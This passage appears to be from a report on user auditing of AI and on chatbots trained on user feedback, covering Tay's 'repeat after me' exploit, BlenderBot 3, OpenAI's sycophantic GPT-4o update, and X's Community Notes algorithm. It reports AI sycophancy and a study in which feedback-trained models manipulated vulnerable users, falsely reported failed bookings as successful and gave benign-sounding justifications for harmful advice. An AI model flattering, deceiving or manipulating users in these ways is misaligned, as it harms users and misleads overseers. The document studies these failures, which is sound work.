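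Students submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports without changing a word, so longer reports did not indicate more careful thought. One student admitted to hardly thinking about the reports when working with the AI. The flagging program may also have influenced the students' verdicts, which could explain some of the higher success rate. Park and colleagues recommend that experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help.

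All of these designed studies were small, and the people who built IndieLabel, WeAudit and the AI helpers also ran the trials. Motahhare Eslami and Kenneth Holstein helped write the paper on everyday audits, the 2022 diary study, the WeAudit paper and the 2026 experiment. Other groups have done little to test their shared view that users make good auditors, though it may well be right. The studies mostly measured how many problems people reported and what practitioners thought of the reports, and they provide little evidence that the audited systems became safer.

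### What makes a report usable

Park and colleagues also showed the students' records to four practitioners who evaluate AI for online shopping. One asked whether she could replay a successful attack under the same conditions after a fix. Others wanted to know how often people had tried each kind of attack, and whether a failure came from the model or from a missing safety filter. One practitioner would pass along any privacy or fairness problem, however rare, while another looked at severity before frequency.

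Suppose a user writes, "Your shopping assistant gives dangerous health advice." A practitioner can do very little with that. A much better report would contain four things:

- An example that someone else can reproduce, with the exact messages, the date and the version of the assistant. The user might have asked what to buy for a mother who can no longer afford her diabetes medicine, and the assistant recommended a herbal supplement.
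- A comparison that changes one detail. If the assistant tells someone who doesn't mention money to see a doctor, the mention of cost is probably what triggers the fault. Swapping the halves of the Twitter photo served the same purpose.
- The harm that could follow, which here is that the mother might go without treatment. Stating it helps the practitioner judge severity, and users may understand the consequences better than the company does.
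- What happened when other people tried it, including how many times the assistant answered safely. Eight bad answers in ten attempts would call for a different response from eight in a thousand.

Lam told Stanford HAI that when participants agreed that Perspective was failing in a specific way, their agreement was a clear argument for changing it. Where people still disagree after looking at the same examples, the report should record the disagreement, because the company then has to make a value judgment.

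### The people who do the work

Collecting all this evidence takes effort, and much of it falls on people the system has already harmed. They are often the best placed to recognise the harm, so a company that looks for the most effective auditors will keep asking the same groups for help. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), based on interviews with 25 users who had recently flagged content, describes even flagging a social media post as voluntary labour, in which people must fit their concerns into the platform's categories and may worry about their privacy. Auditing can also be distressing, because auditors read harmful material and sometimes have to write it themselves.

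Users who report harms in an audit may also never see the system improve. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that developers often consult communities while designing a system but don't return once people are using it. Even a successful audit mostly produces recommendations for practitioners.

Paying users is the simplest way to recognise their work. DeVos and colleagues offered up to $75 in total for an interview, a diary study and a workshop, and some companies pay bounties for reports. But payment doesn't make the material less upsetting or oblige anyone to act on the results. AI helpers might spare people from inventing harmful messages, although Park and colleagues designed theirs mainly to widen the search for problems.

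People can also share descriptions of harm, so that each new participant doesn't have to explain from scratch why a word or picture is hurtful. WeAudit partly does this by letting users see worked examples and one another's explorations. But a shared description may reflect only the views of a group's most influential members. Cha notes that two people from the same group may reasonably interpret one answer in opposite ways, and that one person's view can change. Someone might at first enjoy a chatbot's suggestions of food from their own culture and later see them as stereotyping.

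Personalised systems make this harder, because tests that begin with a blank conversation can miss harms that depend on the user's history with the system. Cha argues that having the system learn from each user what that user finds harmful would again give the most work to minority users. People whom the default misjudges would have to keep correcting it and may have to disclose private facts about their identity to explain why, while people it already suits would need to correct very little. Cha's paper does not measure these burdens. It proposes letting users and communities describe harms as they occur and revise those descriptions over time.

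Communities can also design the tools themselves. Zhao and colleagues held four workshops with 22 public school educators on Oʻahu, Hawaiʻi. The state requires its schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture, and educators worry that AI misrepresents both. When the researchers asked ChatGPT about Captain Cook's relationship with Hawaiʻi, it mentioned his welcome, growing tensions and his death in 1779. It left out his attempt to kidnap a ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Native Hawaiians.

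The educators proposed tools that would identify an answer's sources, show whether it reflected Western or Native Hawaiian accounts, and flag problems. They wanted to trace a source's genealogy, not just see a citation, because in Hawaiian culture it matters how knowledge has been passed down. The workshops produced only designs, so nobody yet knows whether such tools would catch more errors. The findings also come from one group of educators in one place.

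Some of the designs would also help students learn to question what an AI tells them, so teachers would benefit from auditing even if the developer ignored their reports. This partly addresses the complaint that auditors do the work and others benefit. But teachers have little spare time, and checking AI answers already uses up some of the time the technology was supposed to save.

Community members who correct a model's account of their history also create the kind of data that developers want for training. Zhao and colleagues warn that without community control, companies or researchers could take Indigenous knowledge for this purpose and give nothing back. A community would therefore need to agree on who may use its corrections before submitting them.

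## What happened when chatbots were trained on their users' reactions

Auditors report their findings to people who decide how to respond, but developers can also train a model directly on users' reactions. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have each released a chatbot that its users helped to shape, and the results depended largely on how the company controlled users' influence on the model.

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and withdrew it within a day because trolls had got it to post racist and sexist messages. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, reported the apology that Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, published that Friday. Tay has since become the standard warning about chatbots that learn from the public, but at least some of its offensive posts required no learning. According to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016),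 anyone could tweet "repeat after me" at Tay and it would post whatever message came with the request. Lee admitted that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one.

### BlenderBot 3 and the accuracy of its users' ratings

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to American adults in August 2022, partly to collect feedback that a laboratory cannot produce. It is the best publicly documented case of a chatbot learning from its users. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes how users could press thumbs up or thumbs down on any message. After a thumbs down, they could choose a reason, such as off topic, nonsensical or rude, and could also type a comment in the chat.

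The interface also gave users some explanations without their having to ask. They could see the search results or stored memories behind a message, what the chatbot had recorded about them, and when it had detected and avoided an inappropriate reply. Because users saw the inputs themselves, they did not have to rely on the model's own account of its reasons. However, Meta's reports on the project do not measure whether the display helped anyone notice an error.

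The developers reported in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) that people had more than 353,000 conversations with the chatbot and gave about 155,000 pieces of feedback. In the 227,637 conversations the researchers analysed, 31% of users gave at least one thumbs up or down, but they reacted to only about 4% of the chatbot's messages.

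To find out how accurate these reactions were, the researchers paid reviewers to judge nearly 16,000 of the chatbot's messages as good or bad. Three reviewers judged each message, and the majority decided.

| Users' reaction | Messages | Share that reviewers judged good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Thumbs down, inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Thumbs down, off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
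| Thumbs down, nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Thumbs down, other reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |

Reviewers thought that 46% of the messages users had marked inappropriate were good. The complaints were still informative, because reviewers rejected the other 54% but only 17.5% of messages that drew no reaction.

The table also allows a rough estimate of precision and recall. Users gave a thumbs down to about 56,000 messages, and the reviewers' verdicts imply that about 29,000 of these were bad, a precision of 51%. They also imply that the chatbot produced nearly 500,000 bad messages in all, so users caught about 6% of them, which is the recall. The reviewers were not always right either, because they had to guess from the text what the user meant to ask.

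Hostile users gave better feedback than their behaviour would suggest. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter of conversations met this definition. Reviewers judged 45.5% of what people wrote in these conversations to be good, compared with 75.4% in the others. The gap in feedback was much smaller, with reviewers approving of 80.9% of the messages that users liked in adversarial conversations and 91.7% in the rest. In the SafetyMix experiments, by contrast, the standard trolls mislabelled most messages.

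### How Meta trained on the feedback

Meta did not simply reward whatever users liked. The researchers used four steps:

1. They trained a reward model, which predicts whether reviewers would call a message good. It learned from 22,928 reviewers' judgements, 94,428 thumbs up or down from users, and existing collections of safe and unsafe messages.
2. The reward model and a safety classifier labelled the chatbot's past messages, including those nobody had rated. The researchers discarded messages labelled good if they came from conversations with users who had written unsafe things.
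3. They trained the chatbot to imitate the good messages and avoid the bad ones.
4. The new chatbot wrote fresh answers, the reward model labelled those, and the training continued for three rounds in all.

For the bad messages in step 3, they used a method called the Cringe loss. A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. For each word in a bad message, the method picks an alternative that the chatbot rates as likely and trains the chatbot to prefer it. Suppose the chatbot scores the bad word 2 and the alternative 1. The alternative's share is e¹ / (e¹ + e²), or 0.27, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that share, 1.31. If training reverses the two scores, the share rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. The chatbot learns what to avoid without anyone writing a better answer.

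Per item, the reviewers' judgements were far more useful for training than the users' reactions. A reward model trained on 1,931 judgements was right 82.5% of the time, compared with 80.7% for one trained on about 80,000 reactions. Adding the reactions to the 1,931 judgements raised accuracy to 83.8%, but adding them to 19,312 judgements raised it only from 88.8% to 88.9%. The comparison somewhat favours the reviewers, because they also supplied the correct answers for the test.

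Xu and colleagues then tried different kinds of training data on a small version of the chatbot and used the reward model to score its replies.

| Added training data | Replies scored as good |
|---|---|
| None | 83.3% |
| Public dialogue collections, with the Cringe loss | 82.9% |
| All the chatbot's past messages, good and bad alike | 84.2% |
| Users' thumbs up and down, used directly | 85.1% |
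| Labels from a reward model trained only on users' thumbs | 89.5% |
| Labels from the full reward model | 90.4% |
| Labels from the full reward model, two rounds | 94.5% |

Training directly on users' thumbs ratings helped little, probably because users had rated so few messages, whereas a reward model could extend the same judgements to every message. Public collections of good and bad examples did not help at all, and the researchers suspect that they were too unlike real conversations. The users' most useful contribution may have been the conversations themselves, which gave the reward model realistic material to label. The scores are biased in favour of chatbots trained to satisfy the reward model, because the same model did the scoring.

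### Results for BlenderBot 3x

Reviewers compared replies from the full-size chatbot, which Meta called BlenderBot 3x, with the original's in 213 conversations that the reward model had not trained on. They judged 85.3% of the original's replies to be good, compared with 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's after its first, second and third rounds of training. Users also preferred BlenderBot 3x in 957 live conversations, giving a thumbs up to 3.47% of its messages, compared with 2.12% for the original, and a thumbs down to 1.40%, compared with 1.63%.

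The researchers had included only conversations they considered safe in the set of 213, so they tested safety separately, using the small version. They sorted real conversations into four levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, where at least 5% of the messages broke safety rules, the small chatbot replied safely 64.2% of the time before the reward model's labels were used to train it to give answers that people considered good, and 59.8% afterwards.

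Specific safety training worked. The researchers added examples in which the chatbot responds to an unsafe message by calling the topic sensitive and suggesting another, and they used the Cringe loss to discourage that response in safe conversations. The small chatbot then replied safely 99.6% of the time at the hardest level, and the reward model still scored 90.4% of its replies as good. When the researchers used one stock response and did nothing to discourage it elsewhere, the chatbot overused it and the share of good replies fell to 39.7%. An automatic classifier, which the researchers had trained on data from the same deployment, judged safety in these tests.

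The experiments do not show how much each filter contributed to the final result. Xu and colleagues compared the components separately only on the small chatbot, using automatic scores. The three full-size versions had different numbers of training rounds, and from the second round the researchers also added rules for spotting repeated phrases and missing punctuation. They did not train a full-size version without the filter on hostile users, or one without the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The results therefore support the method as a whole, in which reviewers checked the users' reactions, but do not establish that the reactions themselves made the chatbot better.

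### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI gave users' reactions a more direct role in training. In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users, and found that the users who got it liked it.

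Some expert testers, who judge a model by talking to it at length, said this model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against favourable numbers. It relied on the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how clearly the testers warned OpenAI. The company says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Three of them said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created an internal channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. The article also reports that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy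 in 2022.

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. When one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI responded by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

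In an early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from inside OpenAI, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither account gives the weights or describes training a version without the new signal, which would be the obvious way to confirm the cause.

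### How a modest weight can reverse what training rewards

An invented example shows how OpenAI's explanation could work. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 with users. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and user ratings have a weight of w, the totals are:

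- candid answer: 1.0 + 0.4w
- flattering answer: 0.6 + 0.9w

The flattering answer wins when 0.5w is greater than 0.4, so when w is above 0.8.

| Weight of user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | Candid |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.05 | Candid |
| 0.8 | 1.32 | 1.32 | Neither |
| 1.0 | 1.40 | 1.50 | Flattering |

User ratings can change the outcome even when they have less weight than the main signal. At the tipping point they make up 0.8 / 1.8, or 44%, of the total weight. The change is abrupt because training keeps pushing towards whichever answer scores higher. A developer might notice little difference after raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.7, then get a model that flatters people after raising it to 0.9.

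The example also shows how several changes that are harmless on their own can combine badly. Suppose a developer adds two signals that favour flattery, each with the scores in the user column and a weight of 0.5. Either signal alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 1.20 to 1.05, so testing each change separately would find nothing wrong. Together the signals have a weight of 1.0, and the flattering answer wins by 1.50 to 1.40.

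OpenAI's A/B test measured thumbs up and thumbs down, users' preferences between answers, and patterns of use. It was a poor safeguard because training had already rewarded the model for earning thumbs up, so a favourable result partly confirmed that the training had succeeded. If users misjudge flattery, that mistake affects both the training and the test.

### Why people reward flattery

People give higher ratings to answers that take their side, and they often don't recognise those answers as flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' reported or planned actions 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 cases where members of a Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average.

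The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each talked to a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict from their lives. Half talked to a version of GPT-4o that took their side about as often as commercial models do, and half to a version that disapproved of what they had done.

People whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The effects on people's judgement of themselves were larger in the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts.

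Participants often described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest. In the 2025 preprint of the study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, participants mentioned objectivity about as often for the flattering chatbot as for the disapproving one. A thumbs up in such a conversation is probably sincere, so no filter for careless or hostile feedback would remove it. Telling people that the answer came from an AI lowered their trust in it, but flattery still influenced their judgement just as much.

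The experiments have weaknesses as evidence about ratings. According to the preprint, the researchers instructed the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some people may have rated it lower because it was harsh, and a tactful, candid chatbot might have scored better. The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot for comparison, partly because people tended to take neutral answers as approval. In the live chats, nobody established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. All participants were in the United States, and they reported their intentions after a single session.

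Cheng and colleagues argue that developers who train models on users' immediate satisfaction have probably already made them more flattering. Their experiments don't test this because they did not train any models, but other researchers have trained models to study it.

### Models trained to please simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained small models on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. The models had already had safety training and behaved well at first. Within a few rounds, a model acting as a therapist was encouraging users to take drugs or steal, because the simulated users who wanted to do so rewarded it for supporting them. A model acting as a booking assistant, whose users couldn't see the outcome, learned to say that a booking had succeeded when it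 had failed. Kongsilp's later customer service tests had the same weakness, since those customers couldn't see what had happened either.

In the most worrying test, only 2% of the therapy chatbot's users rewarded harmful advice. The researchers had given these users backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and gave them harmful advice while behaving properly with everyone else.

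Average ratings would not reveal this. If approval rises from 20% to 90% among the 2% of users whom the model has learned to exploit, and stays the same for everybody else, average approval rises by 0.02 × 70, or 1.4 percentage points, and an A/B test would record a small improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the problem, because the model scored no differently from the original. OpenAI's evaluations of its April update also looked good, though none tested specifically for sycophancy.

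Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into each round of training barely reduced the therapist's harmful advice, even when those examples made up 75% of the training data, but it did improve the model's scores on the standard tests. They also used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking test, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. Such remarks are harder to filter out because each could be innocent.

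Asking the models to explain themselves would not have exposed the problem either. When the researchers asked them to justify harmful answers, their justifications reliably presented the answers as harmless. The researchers also had some models write out private reasoning before answering, and there the harmful advice almost always came with an appeal to the user's wellbeing.

The users in these experiments were other language models, and Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble. They acknowledge that one setting, in which users had a good experience after taking harmful advice, was unrealistic. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often manipulation develops in commercial products. They do show that it can develop without any hostile user, and that filters and standard tests can fail to catch it.

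### How the same users caused and exposed the fault

ChatGPT's users rewarded flattery with their ratings and complained about it within days of the update. Some of these were probably different people, but one person could easily do both. Someone who presses thumbs up is judging one answer about their own idea, a few seconds after reading it, when a compliment may seem deserved. After a weekend of hearing that every idea is brilliant, the same person may conclude that the compliments mean nothing.

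Public complaints also let people compare results, as Twitter users had done with cropped photos. Ratings are private, so users can't tell from them that the chatbot is praising everyone.

OpenAI also used the ratings in training, but it had people read the complaints, and a few striking examples were enough to make them look for a cause. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

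However, the complaints revealed only the most obvious part of the problem. In March, before the update, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Some of the people most affected by the chatbot may have been writing in to praise it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, released in late March, was also sycophantic, citing a post in which Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version, which became the default again, because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding.

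Over the following months, some people spent many hours a day with a chatbot that agreed with them. The journalists found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. These cases do not show how far the chatbot was to blame, and ratings could not have shown that either. When OpenAI later examined a sample of conversations, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. That proportion is too small to affect an average rating, so OpenAI had to look at what people had written to find them.

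### What OpenAI changed in 2025

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and sometimes offer a version to volunteers before release. It also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy affected the whole industry and had no easy fix, because fully addressing it would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

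For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI changed the training itself. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. In the invented example above, this is like penalizing only the flattering answer. With user ratings weighted at 1.0, any penalty greater than 0.1 would make the candid answer score higher again.

On OpenAI's test of conversations likely to draw out flattery, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI does not say whether it used the same scoring method in training and to produce the test results. If it did, the test would partly measure how well the model had learned to satisfy that method.

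Other changes dealt with users in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, cut unsatisfactory responses in such conversations by 65–80%. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but that it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

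Many users then complained that GPT-5 was cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. In August, OpenAI made it warmer with small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start", and said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* pointed out that the company had not explained how praising a user's question differs from sycophancy. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that "Great question!" had begun to appear in answers where it had not before.

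Altman announced in October that ChatGPT could be more of a friend again, and customers can now choose a personality for it, such as candid or friendly. One group's ratings therefore need not set the tone for everyone. But someone who wants constant agreement can presumably choose the friendliest setting, and Cheng and colleagues found that flattery affected people's judgement just as strongly in a neutral tone as in a friendly one.

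Commercial pressure also remained. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Cheng and colleagues doubt that companies will solve the problem on their own while flattery brings people back. They suggest regulators could require an audit of a model's behaviour before release, including how often it endorses things most people would consider wrong.

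## Community Notes, a volunteer checking system on X

Community Notes is the volunteer fact-checking system on X. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the program that decides which notes to show, and researchers have rerun that program many times. By contrast, OpenAI has not published the ratings or the weights behind its April 2025 update, so outsiders cannot rerun the training to find out what went wrong. Community Notes volunteers mostly judge people's posts rather than AI output, but like a developer who asks the public for feedback, X needs sound verdicts from contributors who may be partisan, careless or dishonest.

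Twitter, now X, launched Community Notes as Birdwatch in January 2021 and opened it worldwide in 2024. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, since updated) reports that 1.4 million people had written or rated at least one note by June 2026. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have launched or tested similar systems.

### From a proposed note to a published one

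Suppose a post presents an old photograph of a flood as today's news. A contributor can propose a note of up to 280 characters that gives the photograph's real date and links to the original report. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and tick reasons such as good sources or a missing key point. The note starts with the status "needs more ratings", and only contributors can see it. If its status changes to "helpful", X shows it to everyone under the post. The author of the post can ask for another review. According to X, its staff cannot edit the note.

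New contributors can only rate notes. They can write their own once their ratings have helped five notes reach a verdict of helpful or not helpful (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025, *Community Notes*). Ratings that go against the eventual verdict count against them. X ignores people's ratings until they have made at least ten, and filters out contributors whose scores are too low (X, *Contributor Scores*). A note's status usually becomes final after two weeks.

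### The bridging formula

Until February 28, 2022, X published a note when at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. People tended to approve of notes from their own political side, so a large faction could push through a one-sided note. X replaced this rule with a bridging formula, which predicts every rating from four parts:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

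A rating counts as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. Leniency is how readily a person approves of notes in general. Positions are points on a line with zero in the middle. X doesn't ask people about their politics, so the program works out the positions from who tends to rate alike. When a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, the last term is positive and the formula predicts a higher rating, so it attributes approval from the note's own side largely to shared position. X normally publishes a note only if its helpfulness value is above 0.4.

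X's 2026 documentation still gives this formula, according to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026). The formula still assigns each person a single position, to avoid fitting quirks in limited data, though X expects to add more positions as the data grow. The live system combines several versions of the formula, including ones for newer regions, smaller language groups and particular topics. It also applies extra checks, such as requiring a note's position to be less than 0.5 from the centre. When Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic formula to the public ratings, notes that X had published scored higher than notes it had rejected in 99.3% of possible pairings.

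To fit the formula, the program adjusts all the values together until it has made this total as small as it can:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of the squared mean, leniency and helpfulness values) + 0.03 × (sum of the squared positions)

The first part measures the prediction errors, and the other two are penalties that discourage large values. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) points out that the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on position. The program therefore attributes ratings to people's positions whenever it can, and a note gets a high helpfulness value only when positions cannot account for its support.

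In an invented example, the overall mean is 0.2 and a hundred people rate each of three notes. None of the raters is unusually strict or lenient, and their earlier ratings have placed each of them at −1 (the left camp) or +1 (the right camp).

| | Left camp | Right camp | Share who found it helpful | Old 84% rule | Helpfulness value | Bridging rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 approve | 0 of 10 approve | 90% | Published | 0.30 | Not published |
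| Note B | 35 of 50 approve | 35 of 50 approve | 70% | Not published | 0.50 | Published |
| Note C | 100 of 100 approve | Nobody rates it | 100% | Published | 0.13 | Not published |

For note A, the program has to predict 1 for the left camp and 0 for the right. It can do this by giving the note a helpfulness of 0.3 and a position of −0.5. The prediction is then 0.2 + 0.3 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for the left camp and 0.2 + 0.3 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for the right. Note B averages 0.7 in both camps, so its position is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.5.

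Note C has unanimous support, but only from the left camp. Its ratings are 0.8 above the mean, which the program can attribute to helpfulness, position or a mixture of the two. Because of the penalties, the best fit attributes five times as much to position as to helpfulness, which leaves only 0.13 for helpfulness. Approval from the right camp would raise that figure, while more approval from the left would hardly change it.

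The formula measures agreement between people who usually disagree, not whether a note is true. It can withhold an accurate note that one side rejects, and it could publish a false one that both sides find convincing.

### How raters behaved after the change

A new rule for counting ratings may also change how people rate. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the eight months before X adopted bridging with the seven months after, using 8,805 English-language notes and 4,367 contributors. Raters' estimated positions became less split into two camps, even among people active in both periods. A measure of how cleanly contributors divided into these camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65.

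At the same time, the share of interactions between contributors that were negative rose from 32% to 39%. Bertani and colleagues suggest this was because newcomers were trying to earn the right to write notes. Spotting an obvious flaw and choosing "not helpful" is often easier than confirming that a source supports a note. Developers who reward reviewers for matching the final verdict could create the same incentive.

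Ten independent evaluators then judged 160 notes, half from each period. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but with so small a sample, the difference could easily be due to chance. The programme was also growing at the time, so the new rule may not have caused all the changes in behaviour.

### Accuracy, spread and delay

The notes X publishes appear to be accurate, at least on one medical subject. In a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, cited by Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, medical professionals checked 205 notes about COVID-19 and judged 97% of them accurate. Notes about vaccines can link to plenty of published evidence, so the figure may not hold for breaking news.

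Notes also slow the spread of the posts they correct. In a 2025 study in the journal *PNAS*, Slaughter and colleagues compared posts that received notes with comparison posts built by combining the records of posts without notes. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) summarises the results. In the 48 hours after a note appeared, the post received 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes than it otherwise would have. Notes that appeared within 12 hours of the post cut later reposts by about half, while those that took longer than 47 hours had very little effect. Other researchers have found that some users delete their posts after a note appears.

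Most notes come too late to reduce a post's total reach by much. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, while a post receives half of its reposts within 6.25 hours on average. If the remaining reposts keep halving every 6.25 hours, about 87% of all reposts happen before the note appears. A 46% cut in the other 13% would prevent about 6% of the total. Posts that attract notes may circulate for longer than average, which would make the benefit larger.

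In a comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, researchers reported that outside criticism of slow notes led X to pilot a new scoring method in November 2025. They also wrote that their own analysis had been possible only because X publishes its data and algorithm.

### Notes that never appear, and notes that disappear

Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues calculated from the public data that only 9.4% of notes since the start of 2024 had ended up as "helpful". Another 87.1% still needed more ratings, and raters had rejected the rest. Many of the unpublished notes may not deserve to appear, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that X never showed 74% of the accurate notes it examined about the 2024 American election.

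A note's chance of being published depends heavily on its subject. Andreou and Sirivianos sorted about 490,000 notes by topic and found that X had published 27.2% of those about scams and fraud, 21.7% about AI and technology, 7.4% about elections and 6.7% about immigration. People on both political sides want to stop a fake cryptocurrency giveaway, but they often disagree about what is misleading in a post about immigration.

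Andreou and Sirivianos also argue that a single line cannot represent all of this disagreement. Two people may share the same politics and still disagree about whether to trust health agencies, news outlets and official statistics. When the researchers gave every rater and note a second position, the formula predicted unseen ratings better, but adding a third barely improved the predictions further. They interpret the second position as trust in institutions.

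This second kind of disagreement matters for publication. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that also barely divided them on the second line, but 11.7% of those that divided them most on it. The notes that divided raters most on this line may be less helpful on their merits, since their helpfulness values stayed low with either version of the formula. But X's version cannot record that people with one attitude to institutions found them helpful.

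Published notes can also disappear. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs studied 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 and found that 30.2% later lost their status and were no longer shown. Notes received many more ratings once they were visible. People who usually agreed with the writer tended to become more supportive, while those who usually disagreed tended to become more opposed, and the researchers' calculations suggest that the opponents caused much of the disappearance. Notes about health or politics, and notes on posts by influential users, were the most likely to disappear. Some withdrawals may have been right, since displayed notes get more scrutiny.

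Some opposition to notes is organised. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that became public about three hours after it was proposed. The Telegram channel of the account it corrected then asked more than 160,000 subscribers to rate it as not helpful, and after about a day the note was no longer public. The timing suggests that the appeal worked, but notes also disappear without a campaign. Reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and one other. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, which Wack and colleagues summarise, coordinated groups of 5–20% of raters could block all the helpful notes on a chosen kind of content.

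Community Notes might work better if reliable raters had more influence. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) observe in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that X's formula treats all raters equally after accounting for their positions, and they propose weighting raters by quality. If quality is measured by agreement with the eventual verdict, the weighting may push minority raters to follow the majority. Another proposal would favour raters whose judgements are consistent, even when they disagree with most people. Filters for AI feedback also have difficulty telling dissent from carelessness.

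### The limits of volunteer effort

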